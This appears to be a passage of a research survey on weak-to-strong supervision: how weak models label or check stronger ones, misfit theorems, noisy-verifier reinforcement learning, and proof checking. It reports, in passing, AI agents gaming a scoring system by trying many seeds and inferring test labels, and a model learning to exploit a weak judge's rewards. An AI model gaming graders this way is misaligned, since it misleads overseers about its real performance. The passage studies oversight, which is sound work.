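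4. So weak supervisors should check.

Plenty of evidence supports the idea that judging an answer takes less skill than producing one. Multiplying two primes to check a factorisation is much easier than finding them, and Leike's observation about the InstructGPT workers suggests that people, too, are better at evaluating than at writing. But some of checking's apparent advantage comes from the scoring. Random guessing gets half of all verdicts right and almost no open-ended problems, so a model that gets 30% of problems and 60% of verdicts right isn't twice as good at checking as at solving. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) corrects for this by subtracting the score of a checker that always gives the likelier verdict.

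A task that is easy to check in theory can still be too hard for a particular model to check. Song and colleagues tested this on 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. Qwen-2 7B solved 2% of them, and filtering its own answers brought no gain. Qwen-2 72B solved 9%, and filtering added 17 points. Song and colleagues suspect that the smaller models lacked the reasoning needed to check a grid and had seen far more checked maths than checked Sudoku in training. A defender of the argument can reply that a short program checks a Sudoku perfectly, so the smaller models only need access to one.

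A more serious objection is that checking is harder than answering for some tasks. Writing a computer program that eventually stops is easy, but no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it stops. The writer can choose a program that is easy to understand, while the checker has to handle any program it is given. One reply is to let the checker reject any answer that comes without an argument it can follow. This keeps the FPR low but lowers the TPR, and it requires the strong model to explain its answers.

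I think the argument is weakest where it moves from tasks to models. The claim that checking is easier than solving compares two tasks for the same model, but weak supervision depends on whether the weak model can check well enough to catch the strong model's mistakes. A first-year student may well find it easier to check a proof than to write one, and still miss the error in a professor's proof. The results on stronger generators suggest that this happens with language models too, and that the advantage of checking shrinks as the gap in ability between the models grows.

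Developers might still be able to keep the gap between the checker and the model manageable. They could use each generation of models to check the next, or have the strong model criticise its own solutions to help the checker, as in the debate experiments. Such methods are needed because the ease of checking isn't enough by itself.

A supervisor could be much better at checking than at solving and still teach a stronger model more by labelling, because a verdict carries less information than a solution. Only training experiments can show whether this happens.

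### A proof checker that solves nothing

A supervisor can check answers very well without being able to solve the problems. Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, has a small program called the kernel that tests whether each step of a proof follows from fixed rules. The kernel can't find proofs, so it would be useless as a labeller. As a checker of proofs written in Lean, it has a J of almost exactly 1, because it accepts valid proofs and, barring a bug, rejects invalid ones.

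In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) in the newsletter Understanding AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Several independent checks confirmed it, and a day after the release the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

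The kernel avoids the problem that Zhou and colleagues found because its rules don't depend on how persuasive a step looks. A stronger model may be better at finding valid proofs, but it can't get an invalid step accepted by writing it well. This kind of checker can therefore be arbitrarily weaker than the model it checks.

However, somebody has to write the whole proof in Lean, because the kernel can't check a proof in English. It also can't check whether the formal statement at the top of the file means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. People have to judge that, though reading a statement and its definitions is far less work than reading 17 million lines. Most of the tasks for which developers want supervision have no such formal language, so this success doesn't carry over to them.

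### Recognising a fact without being able to recall it

Song and colleagues used trivia questions to test whether checking helps with factual questions. Qwen-2 72B answered 41% of them correctly, and filtering its own answers changed that by less than one percentage point. Smaller versions of the model did no better. Song and colleagues concluded that a model either has the relevant knowledge or doesn't, and that checking adds little.

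Davidson and colleagues found what looks like the opposite. They invented 150 facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on ten differently worded sentences about each. The models consistently learned to recognise the right answer before they could give it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to give the answer collapsed, while their ability to recognise it declined more slowly.

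The same difference turned up in GPT 5.4 when the questions were about real basketball scores. For NBA games from around 2013, it gave the correct score half the time. Shown a score and asked whether it was right, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and 12% of the altered ones, a J of 0.68. As a labeller, it would supply a wrong target for every other game. If two people disagreed about a score and one of them was right, it would accept only the correct score about 70% of the time and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time. (In the remaining cases it would accept both or neither.)

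These results are compatible with the trivia result because the wrong answers came from different sources. Song and colleagues had models check their own wrong answers, which a model is already likely to rate as correct. Davidson and colleagues made up the wrong scores themselves. The studies also used different models and measures. Davidson and colleagues compared recognition with recall, while Song and colleagues compared answers before and after filtering.

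A weak model checking a strong one falls in between, since the wrong answers come from another model but may be ones the weak model would also have given. Two further experiments by Davidson and colleagues suggest which wrong answers a weak checker would accept. In the first, they retrained models on sentences giving a different cure. The models named the new cure but still accepted the old one, and none of the new training sentences had included a statement that the old cure was wrong. In the second, they asked frontier models which song had held a given position in the American charts in a given week. The models were worse at rejecting a song that had held that position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten.

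If a strong model's factual mistakes tend to be outdated or nearly right, a weak checker will probably accept more than 12% of them. None of these experiments used a weaker model to check a stronger model's facts, so it is hard to say how many more.

### Choosing between research proposals

Some tasks have neither a set of rules nor a known answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. A version of Claude wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was confident about both and scored them at least two points apart on a five-point scale. A model passes on a pair if it prefers the same proposal as the researcher.

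Other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and every other model was too close to 50% to rule out guessing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (2026), Sarah Wang reports a November rerun with newer models, in which two scored near chance and Astra scored below it.

Some of the failures have little to do with research. Swapping the order of two proposals moved the models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although their instructions warned against this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs of proposals that shared a question.

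However, these scores measure agreement with researchers who often disagreed with one another. Before the discussions and the selection of confident judgements, they agreed only 53% of the time. They had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. A model that disagrees with the researchers could in principle be right, and nobody has run the proposed projects to find out.

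Models do much better when they are tested on doing research. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models a fixed research problem and had them design a series of experiments, while a separate coding agent ran each one and reported back. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the best human attempts, with an estimated 2.3-fold advantage in compute efficiency (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken first place, and adds that the benchmark has critics and that leaked information may have helped.

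GPT-6.2 Astra leads at designing experiments in *TasteVal*, but in Wang's rerun of *TASTE* it did no better than chance at predicting which proposals researchers prefer. This is some evidence against the idea that checking is the easier job, though the two tests aren't directly comparable. In *TasteVal*, a model sees each experiment's result before choosing the next, and its final score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, whereas in *TASTE* it has to judge a plan before any results exist. A checker that could run a small pilot of each proposal might do much better, but it would then be doing some of the research itself.

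## How can a strong model do better than the weak labels it learns from?

A strong model can outperform its labeller when it already represents the task well and needs the labels only to identify which task to perform. For example, a model that has read millions of film reviews has probably learned how people express approval, but it still has to learn that it should sort reviews by approval rather than by length or genre. Labels that are right 70% of the time are enough for that.

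Random mistakes in the labels average out, as in the earlier house-price example. Suppose 25 similar questions have the same correct answer, and a labeller has a 30% chance of getting each one wrong. A student that answers all 25 with the majority label will be right about 98% of the time.

Weak models' mistakes are rarely random, though. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) points out that a weak model gives the same input the same wrong label every time, so its errors don't average out. The strong model can do better than the weak model only if it doesn't learn these mistakes.

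Large models seem bad at learning small models' mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their supervisor's errors less often than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to copy them. The larger students still copied some errors, and copied more as training went on, especially when the supervisor was much weaker than the student.

Burns and colleagues also found signs that weak labels bring out knowledge the student already has. On a set of language tasks, they used correct answers to train a simple linear classifier to predict the answer from the student's internal activations. The classifier was right 72% of the time before any fine-tuning and 78% after the student was fine-tuned on weak labels, so training on partly wrong labels had made the right answers easier to read from the activations. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct answers gave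 82%.

### Why disagreeing with the labels can be a good sign

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions a student improves on its labeller by at least its misfit, which is the amount by which it fails to reproduce the weak labels:

student's error ≤ labeller's error − misfit

Each term is an average squared difference. The two errors compare predictions with the truth, and the misfit compares the student's predictions with the weak labels. The proof needs these conditions:

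- The task is to predict a number.
- The student picks, from a fixed set of functions, the one closest to the weak labels across all the data.
- The set is convex, which means that a blend of any two functions in it is also in it. Training only the last linear layer of a network satisfies this.
- The correct function is in the set.

The labeller can be any function at all.

Suppose again that house prices rise in a straight line with floor area and that the student can learn only straight lines. Prices are in thousands of pounds.

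| Floor area | True price | Weak label | Student's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m² | 100 | 120 | 110 |
| 100 m² | 200 | 190 | 210 |
| 150 m² | 300 | 320 | 310 |

The labeller's average squared error is (20² + 10² + 20²)/3 = 300. The misfit is (10² + 20² + 10²)/3 = 200, and the student's squared error is 10² = 100, which equals 300 − 200. The student avoided the part of the error that came from the bend in the labels because it couldn't copy that bend, but it did copy the average overpricing of £10,000.

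The proof is geometric. The weak labels, the student and the truth are the corners of a triangle, and the student is the point in its set closest to the labels. If the angle at the student's corner were less than a right angle, a small step towards the truth would bring the student closer to the labels, and the step would stay inside the set because the set is convex. No point in the set is closer to the labels than the student, so the angle is at least a right angle. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from labels to truth is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances.

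Measuring the misfit doesn't require correct answers, because it only compares the student with the labels. A developer without an answer key could therefore estimate how much a student had gained, but only by assuming that the student can represent the truth. Charikar and colleagues tested a case where the labeller had the better representation by swapping the two models. The student still disagreed with the labels, but the misfit now measured how much accuracy the student had lost.

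A larger model doesn't always have a better representation. When Charikar and colleagues cut the pretraining data from ten practice tasks with 2,000 examples each to five with 250 each, an 8-layer network learned a worse representation than a 2-layer one. Disagreeing with the smaller network's labels then made the larger network's predictions worse than those labels.

The rule held roughly on real data. Charikar and colleagues trained a larger network on molecules that tiny networks had labelled with properties such as solubility, and the gains closely tracked the misfit. On one dataset, they ranked eight labellers by error minus misfit, and the top-ranked labeller also produced the best student. But that student's error was 1.07, above the formula's maximum of 0.90. A relaxed version of the theorem adds error terms for a student that can't represent the truth exactly and is trained on limited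 data, and these terms were evidently not small.

Most language-model experiments involve choosing between answers rather than predicting numbers. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. It also replaces the convex set with blends of several strong models, which adds an error term that shrinks to zero as the number of models grows. The theorem still doesn't cover fine-tuning a whole language model, because that changes the representation as well as the last layer.

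### When a student corrects a wrong label

For classification, Lang and colleagues give conditions under which a student will correct wrong labels without seeing any right ones. In words, they are roughly these:

- Within each class, the labeller is right more often than it is wrong.
- The wrongly labelled examples have many rightly labelled neighbours. For text, a neighbour could be a paraphrase.
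- The student gives most examples the same answer as most of their neighbours.
- The student fits the weak labels fairly well overall.

To copy a wrong label, such a student would also have to get many correctly labelled neighbouring examples wrong. It would fit the data better by ignoring the wrong label.

Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews with an extremely weak labeller that called a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if it appeared less often, and gave no label otherwise. A student that only counts words could reproduce this rule perfectly by giving all its weight to those two words, and would learn nothing else. Lang and colleagues instead trained a linear classifier on the output of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that gives sentences with similar meanings similar representations.

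The student improved on the rule for negative reviews but not for positive ones. Among negative reviews that contained either word, the rule mislabelled 11%, and the student mislabelled 4% in the worst of five runs. Among positive reviews, the rule mislabelled 33% and the student mislabelled 35%. The neighbour condition predicted this difference. The neighbourhoods of correctly labelled reviews covered the mislabelled ones better among negative reviews (a score of 0.85) than among positive ones (0.50).

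The student also learned to classify reviews containing neither word, though it had seen no such reviews in training. Its worst error rates on these were 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) trace a strong model's ability to correct weak labels to examples that contain both a pattern the weak model can use and one that only the strong model can use. For example, a review might call a film "incredible" and also say that the writer has seen it four times. A weak model that relies on the word "incredible" labels the review correctly, and the strong model can learn from that label that people rewatch good films. It can then classify a review that mentions only the repeat viewings.

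### Errors that more labels don't remove

In the house-price example, the student keeps its £10,000 error however many labels it gets. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, show that label refinement, a popular remedy, has a similar problem. The strong model sees some of the weak model's answers as examples, or one weak answer to correct, and writes new answers. Developers then train the strong model on the new answers instead of the weak ones.

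Somerstep and colleagues treat the strong model as a mixture of "concepts", such as different personas it can adopt. The weak model's answers show which concepts people want, but they also contain errors. Under these assumptions, training directly on the weak answers teaches the strong model some of those errors. Refinement can remove many of them, because the strong model writes the new answers itself. But it has to infer the intended concept from imperfect examples, so some of its answers come from the wrong one. Some error remains with either method, however much data is used.

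A third procedure does reach the right answer in their model. It separates the concepts in the strong model's output and uses the weak answers only to choose among them. The weak model's job is then closer to checking than to labelling. Somerstep and colleagues call the procedure idealised and doubt it would work for tasks like mathematical reasoning, where nobody knows how to separate the concepts.

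The researchers tested an approximation on an easy case, teaching GPT-4o-mini a persona using four weaker models. Training on the weak models' answers made it less accurate, while refinement kept its accuracy but transferred the persona only partly. Grouping the strong model's own answers into clusters, then training on the cluster most like the weak answers, kept its accuracy and transferred the persona. The experiment suits the theory unusually well because the strong model's own answers already included the desired persona.

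### What the first large study found

Burns and colleagues ran their experiments in 2023, before this theory existed. The table shows how much of the gap their students recovered on each kind of task.

| Task family | What the weak model produced | Gap recovered by plain training | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks | A probability that an answer is correct | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students | An added confidence loss |
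| Chess puzzles | A move | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, and over 40% for some closely matched pairs | Intermediate models |
| Preferences between chatbot replies | A prediction of which reply people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Extra training on the text of the replies |

The students probably knew more about the language tasks beforehand than about the other tasks. On many of the language tasks, the largest models did about as well with five correct examples in the prompt as after fine-tuning on correct answers. In chess, with the same supervisor, larger students recovered less of the gap. Burns and colleagues got better results there by training a slightly larger model on the weak labels, having it label puzzles for the next size up, and so on. The same method brought only small improvements on the language tasks and none on preferences.

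The confidence loss trains the student partly on its own predictions. Suppose the weak label puts the probability that an answer is correct at 0.3, and the student puts it at 0.9. The method rounds the student's figure up to 1 and averages it with the label, so with equal weights the new target is 0.65. The target now favours "correct", although the weak label favoured "incorrect". With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median gap recovered on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

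It made small students do slightly worse. It also helped little, or did some harm, when the supervisor and student were close in ability, and on datasets where larger models did worse even with correct labels.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* later reported a clearer failure of the confidence loss, which reinforces the student's own opinions and so can only help where they are better than the labels. GPT-2 labelled yes-or-no reading questions from the BoolQ dataset to train a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. GPT-2 scored 64.9%, and the student scored 65.9% with plain training. With the confidence loss, the student fell to 62.2%, below its supervisor, for a PGR of −0.11. On science questions, the confidence loss raised the PGR for the same pair of models from 0.46 to 0.61.

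The poor results on preferences matter most for chatbots, because developers use models of human preferences to train them. Extra training on the replies, without showing which ones people preferred, helped the student recover another 10 to 20 percentage points of the gap. That fits the idea that the student first needs a good representation of the task.

### Learning from a weak model's reasoning

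A weak model can also supply its full reasoning for a stronger model to train on. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* reports that students trained this way recovered up to 94% of the gains from reinforcement learning on the MATH benchmark. The student in that result, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, was already slightly better than its teacher, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that scored 59.0%.

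| Reasoning used to train the student | Student's score on MATH |
|---|---|
| None | 60.2% |
| 0.5B teacher, all solutions | 52.0% |
| 0.5B teacher, solutions with right answers only | 69.2% |
| 1.5B teacher, all solutions | 71.2% |
| 1.5B teacher, solutions with wrong answers only | 70.2% |
| 1.5B teacher, solutions with right answers only | 79.0% |
| None, but reinforcement learning with correct answers | 80.2% |

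The 94% comes from the run that kept only solutions with right answers, which required an answer key. Keeping all of the same teacher's solutions gave 58%. The teachers had also learned to reason through reinforcement learning that used correct answers.

The study's measure of recovery can also hide a failure because, like PGR, it uses the teacher's score as the floor. Training on all of the 0.5-billion-parameter teacher's solutions lowered the student's score by 8 points. But the teacher scored only 32.2%, so the student still counts as having recovered 41% of the gap.

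More surprisingly, training only on the solutions with wrong answers helped the student almost as much as training on everything the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher wrote. The student apparently learned how to lay out a long solution and relied on its own ability to get the steps right. In one example, its answer grew from 307 tokens to 984 and kept the structure of the teacher's solution but corrected the calculation errors.

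Here too, a teacher's accuracy was a poor guide to how well its student would do. On a 40-problem competition, a 32-billion-parameter teacher without reasoning training solved 17 problems, and the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model solved 11. The larger teacher's student solved 16, and the smaller teacher's student solved 21. Those numbers are small, but the smaller teacher's student also scored higher on MATH (71.2% versus 67.2%).

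Training on a weak model's reasoning doesn't always help. When Somerstep and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on weaker models' answers to school maths problems, its mathematical reasoning didn't improve. A weak model's reasoning probably helps most when the stronger model can already carry out the steps but doesn't yet write them down.

### Deciding which labels to trust

If a student knows some answers better than its labeller, it makes sense to use the weak labels only for the other questions. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* does this by training the student to predict whether it can answer a question. If the estimated probability is above 0.8, the method uses the student's own answer as the label. Otherwise, it blends the weak label with the labels of similar questions, which is roughly in line with the neighbour condition.

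With a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model as the labeller and the 14-billion-parameter model as the student, PGR rose from 0.45 to 0.71 on science questions, from 0.18 to 0.41 on BoolQ, and from 0.21 to 0.45 on a set of commonsense questions. The weak model produced only probabilities for yes-or-no questions, so these gains came from using the student's existing knowledge better.

The student needs correct answers to some other set of questions to learn when it knows the answer. The experiments used a science dataset called ARC, and the skill carried over to reading and commonsense questions but not to maths. After training on ARC, a maths problem the model could solve got a higher score than one it couldn't 48% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even with training on maths problems, the model reached only 69%.

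Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, look for signs of a mistake inside the weak model instead. As the weak model finishes an answer, a small network uses the model's internal activations to estimate the probability that the answer is right. The student then trains only on the labels with the highest estimates. The small network also learns from questions with known answers, but these can come from a different benchmark in the same format.

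How much this filter helped depended on the models. The weak teacher, a 1-billion-parameter OLMo2 model, scored 43.1% on multiple-choice questions, while the 13-billion-parameter student scored 73.8% before training on weak labels. Randomly selected weak labels raised the student's score to 74.7%, the most trusted ones to 80.9%, and the same number of correct labels to 81.2%. In the Qwen3 family, random weak labels had already raised the largest student from 79.4% to 86.0%, so the filter could add only about a point. Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure recovery from the untrained student's score, which is a stricter baseline than the teacher's score when the student starts so far ahead.

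In chess, a strong model learned more from a filtered set of weak labels than from correct ones. The weak model, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, solved 6.9% of puzzles. A 14-billion-parameter student trained on the weak model's most trusted moves solved 44.1%, compared with 39.9% for a student trained on an equal number of correct moves. About 95% of the trusted moves matched the dataset's answers. Replacing the rest with the dataset's answers made the student slightly worse, and a chess engine often rated the weak model's move higher in those cases.

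Most of the advantage came from the choice of puzzles. The filter favoured easier ones, but that can't fully explain the advantage, because a student trained on a random set of equal difficulty reached only 35.9%. Without any training, the students solved none of the puzzles in this test, and the largest student reached 38.1% even with random weak labels. It probably learned from the labels what kind of answer to give as well as which moves were good.

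Such filters have two limitations. The largest OLMo2 student scored only 41.5% on the chess puzzles when trained on trusted labels, compared with 54.5% when trained on correct ones. A filter trained on one format, such as multiple-choice questions, also worked less well on another, such as chess.

### AI agents that search for better methods

The largest improvement over earlier methods came when Wen and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on the problem as AI agents, which raised the PGR from 0.23 to 0.97. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000. In these experiments, the weak model picked the better of two chat replies, and the student hadn't yet learned to follow instructions.

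Several of the agents' methods rely heavily on information already in the student model. One, with a PGR of 0.93, searches the student's activations for a direction that reverses when the two replies swap places. This direction may track quality, but the weak labels are needed to determine which end means "better". The method then gives most weight to training examples where the label and the direction agree.

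Another method combines the two models' predictions using Bayes' rule, and has a PGR of 0.78. Suppose the student gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, the weak label favours B, and the method estimates that the weak model is right 60% of the time on pairs like this one. The odds for A are then 4 × (0.4/0.6), or about 2.7 to 1, which is a probability of 73%. The student trains on that probability instead of the weak label.

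The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some abused this by trying many random seeds and keeping the one that scored best, and by changing one prediction at a time to work out individual test labels from the change in score. The 0.97 result may therefore be too high.

As a fairer test, Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' methods on new data, in maths and code, allowing changes to the settings but not to the methods. The better one reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, according to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* (April 2026). The other worked on maths but failed on code. It depended on the student's untrained judgements, which were much worse for code.

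A similar weakness explains why one of the agents' methods, based on Bayes' rule, brought no clear gain when applied to Claude Sonnet 4 at production scale. The untrained model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they didn't draw out what the model knew, because they asked it to answer with only A or B and didn't try letting it reason first.

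## How can a strong model improve from a weak checker's verdicts?

A checker helps when it throws out a larger share of the strong model's wrong answers than of its right ones. Suppose the strong model writes 1,000 answers and 600 are right. A checker with a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.8 and a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.4 accepts 480 of the right answers and 160 of the 400 wrong ones. Of the 640 accepted answers, 75% are right. In general, if the strong model is right with probability p,

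share of accepted answers that are right = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR).

With an FPR of 0.8, the checker accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, so the share of accepted answers that are right stays at 60%, the same as without a checker. With an FPR of 0.9, the share falls to about 57%, so filtering does harm. Like the generation-verification gap, the formula doesn't include the checker's own success at solving the problems.

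The accepted answers that a strong model trains on can be mostly right overall but mostly wrong on hard problems. Suppose the 1,000 answers come from 500 easy problems, where the strong model is right 95% of the time, and 500 hard ones, where it is right 25% of the time. The checker still accepts 640 answers, and 75% of them are right. But on the hard problems it accepts 100 right answers and 150 wrong ones. In practice, the share of right answers among those accepted on hard problems would probably be even lower, since Zhou and colleagues found that checkers reject more right answers as problems get harder.

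### From accepted answers to a better model

Training the strong model on the accepted answers can make the improvement permanent. Ideally, the model learns to give right and wrong answers in the same proportions as the accepted set, so it is now right 75% of the time. If the same checker then filters a new batch from the trained model with the same error rates, 86% of the accepted answers are right, and after a third round 92% are. Each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by TPR/FPR, which is 2 here. With an FPR of 0.9, the same procedure lowers the model's accuracy from 60% to 57%, then 54%, then 51%.

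Reinforcement learning does something similar in many small steps. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses how checker errors affect group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Like the training in Wang's judge experiment, GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the average reward for attempts at the same problem.

Suppose the reward is 1 if the checker accepts an answer and 0 if it doesn't. A right answer then earns TPR on average and a wrong one earns FPR. The difference is Youden's J, so, as Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, put it in a slightly different notation,

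expected reward = FPR + J × (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong).

From here, a few steps lead to the direction of learning.

1. The average reward over all attempts at a problem is FPR + pJ.
2. A right answer therefore beats the average by (1 − p)J, and a wrong one falls short of it by pJ.
3. GRPO divides these differences by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. The gap between right and wrong answers becomes J/σ.

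In the running example, J is 0.4 and the average reward is 0.64. Right answers score 0.16 above the average and wrong ones score 0.24 below it. If the FPR is 0.9 instead, J is −0.1. Right answers then score 0.04 below the new average and wrong ones score 0.06 above it, so training makes wrong answers more common.

Rad and colleagues turn this into an equation for how fast the model's accuracy on a problem changes. In the simplest case, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer,

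rate of change of p = learning rate × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)².

One factor of p(1 − p) appears because the update needs both right and wrong attempts to compare. The other comes from how language models convert internal scores into probabilities, since a small change in a score changes the probability most when the probability is near one half. Everything on the right-hand side except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J determines whether the model gets better or worse.

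If the model never solves a problem, p is 0 and so is its rate of change. A perfect checker gives every attempt the same reward, so the update does nothing. An imperfect checker may accept some wrong attempts and make them more likely, but training has no right answers to reinforce. Learning is also slow on problems the model rarely solves. With a perfect checker, the equation makes it about 12 times slower at 5% accuracy than at 50%.

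### What the equation leaves out

According to the equation, a model trained with a checker whose J is small but positive ends up where a perfect checker would take it, only more slowly. Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate". It holds only if J stays positive throughout training. If the error rates drift, the equation still gives the direction of change at each moment, but a model that improves at first can later get worse. Some drift is likely because the strong model changes during training, and Zhou and colleagues found that checkers accept a larger share of wrong answers when stronger models write them. The model may also learn to exploit the checker's mistakes.

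Many developers add a penalty for moving too far from the original model (a KL penalty), which also changes the prediction. The model then settles where the effect of the rewards balances the penalty. If J is positive, the model ends up better than it started, but a lower J weakens the effect of the rewards, so here noise does affect the final accuracy.

A problem may also have several correct solutions. Rad and colleagues show that even with a positive J, the solution method that was most common at the start gradually replaces the others, whether or not it is the best one, so the model becomes more reliable but its solutions become less varied.

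### Experiments with random mistakes

Rad and colleagues tested the equation by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 Python problems. They judged each program by running it on a set of tests, then flipped some of the verdicts at random. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. The table gives averages over five runs.

| TPR | FPR | J | Problems solved after training |
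|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.16% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |

The direction of change matches the sign of J in every row, and a J only slightly below zero was enough to ruin the model. It is less clear whether noise affects only the speed of that change. Training stopped after two passes through the data, when the models with noisier verdicts were still behind, so nobody knows if they would have caught up.

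The two rows with a J of 0.3 differ by more than a point, which the equation may explain. On a problem that the model solves 13% of the time, J/σ is more than twice as large for the strict checker (TPR 0.3, FPR 0) as for the lenient one (TPR 1, FPR 0.7). The two values are equal at 50%, and above that the lenient checker's is larger. So wrongly accepting answers should do more damage than wrongly rejecting them on problems the model usually fails, and less on problems it usually solves.

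Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that a larger model could tolerate a lot of noise. They trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems with three tests each, using the share of tests passed as the reward. With some probability, they swapped passes and failures on every test for all the model's attempts at a problem.

| Chance of inverting the results | J | Average score late in training |
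|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.890 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.884 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.884 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.870 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.355 |

These are averages over three to six runs, and the uncertainty is larger than some of the differences. At 20% noise, for example, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Noise that inverts all the results for a problem is unusually easy to cope with. It reverses the whole update, so at 30% noise, 70% of the updates push the right way and 30% push exactly the opposite way. The average update still pushes the right way, with 40% of its clean strength. When Plesner and colleagues instead inverted results for individual attempts or tests, which scrambles the comparison between attempts, 10% noise lowered the best score from 0.900 to about 0.86. They had only two runs of each kind to compare.

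Both experiments also redrew the noise each time a problem came up, so neither tested the consistent mistakes that weak models tend to make. Later updates wouldn't cancel those mistakes.

### Mistakes with a pattern

A positive J (the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted) may not be enough for a model to improve when the checker's mistakes follow a pattern. In one experiment, Cai and colleagues made the checker accept 20% of wrong answers. It rejected 5% of right answers in a standard format and 45% in riskier formats, such as decimals. J was 0.75 for the standard format and 0.35 for the others, so under the simple theory the model should have improved. But the average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on six maths benchmarks fell from 20.3% to 17.6%.

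The model did much better, reaching 31.2%, when Cai and colleagues corrected the rewards for the checker's error rates:

corrected reward = (verdict − FPR) / J

With a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.4, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.5 and a rejected one gets −1. A right answer then receives 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 1 on average, and a wrong one receives 0.4 × 1.5 − 0.6 × 1 = 0, as with a perfect checker. However, GRPO's usual scaling within each group would cancel this correction, so Cai and colleagues used the corrected rewards without that scaling. Leaving out the scaling may account for some of the improvement. The correction also needs estimates of the error rates, which usually require some correct answers.

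### Training on a real judge's verdicts

Random flips are a poor substitute for a real model's mistakes, so Plesner and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B on the verdicts of two language models. These models read each program and, without running it, predicted whether it would pass each test.

| Source of the reward | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.487 | 0.487 |
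| Qwen3 4B judge | 0.704 | 0.652 |
| Qwen3 30B judge | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| Running the tests | 0.900 | 0.884 |

Only the 4B judge was smaller than the model it was training. At the best point, its verdicts recovered about 53% of the gap between the score before training and the best score from running the tests, while the 30B judge's verdicts recovered 93%. Plesner and colleagues ran each judge only once. The score under the 4B judge peaked early and then declined while the judge's rewards kept rising, which suggests that the model was learning to get higher rewards from the judge rather than to give better answers.

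Both judges accepted over 90% of the correct programs' tests, so the 4B judge probably had trouble with incorrect programs. This is uncertain because each judge graded a different model's work as training went on.

Some of the improvement may have little to do with programming. Before training, the model often used up its token limit without finishing an answer. In the noise experiments, answers without a code block also received a penalty that the noise did not affect. Even at 50% noise, where the test results carried no information, the average best score was 0.599. A model can apparently gain quite a lot just by learning to finish and format its answers, so a weak judge may improve coding skill by less than the gains shown in the table.

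Cai and colleagues also tried real judges, this time in maths. In one version, a program checked whether the final answer matched the known one. In a second, a lightweight language model judged the answers. In a third, the language model reviewed some of the answers the program had rejected and could overturn the rejection. A fourth used those reviews to estimate how often the program wrongly rejected answers, and adjusted the training updates accordingly.

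| Model in training | Before training | Program | Judge | Program with appeals | Appeals and adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
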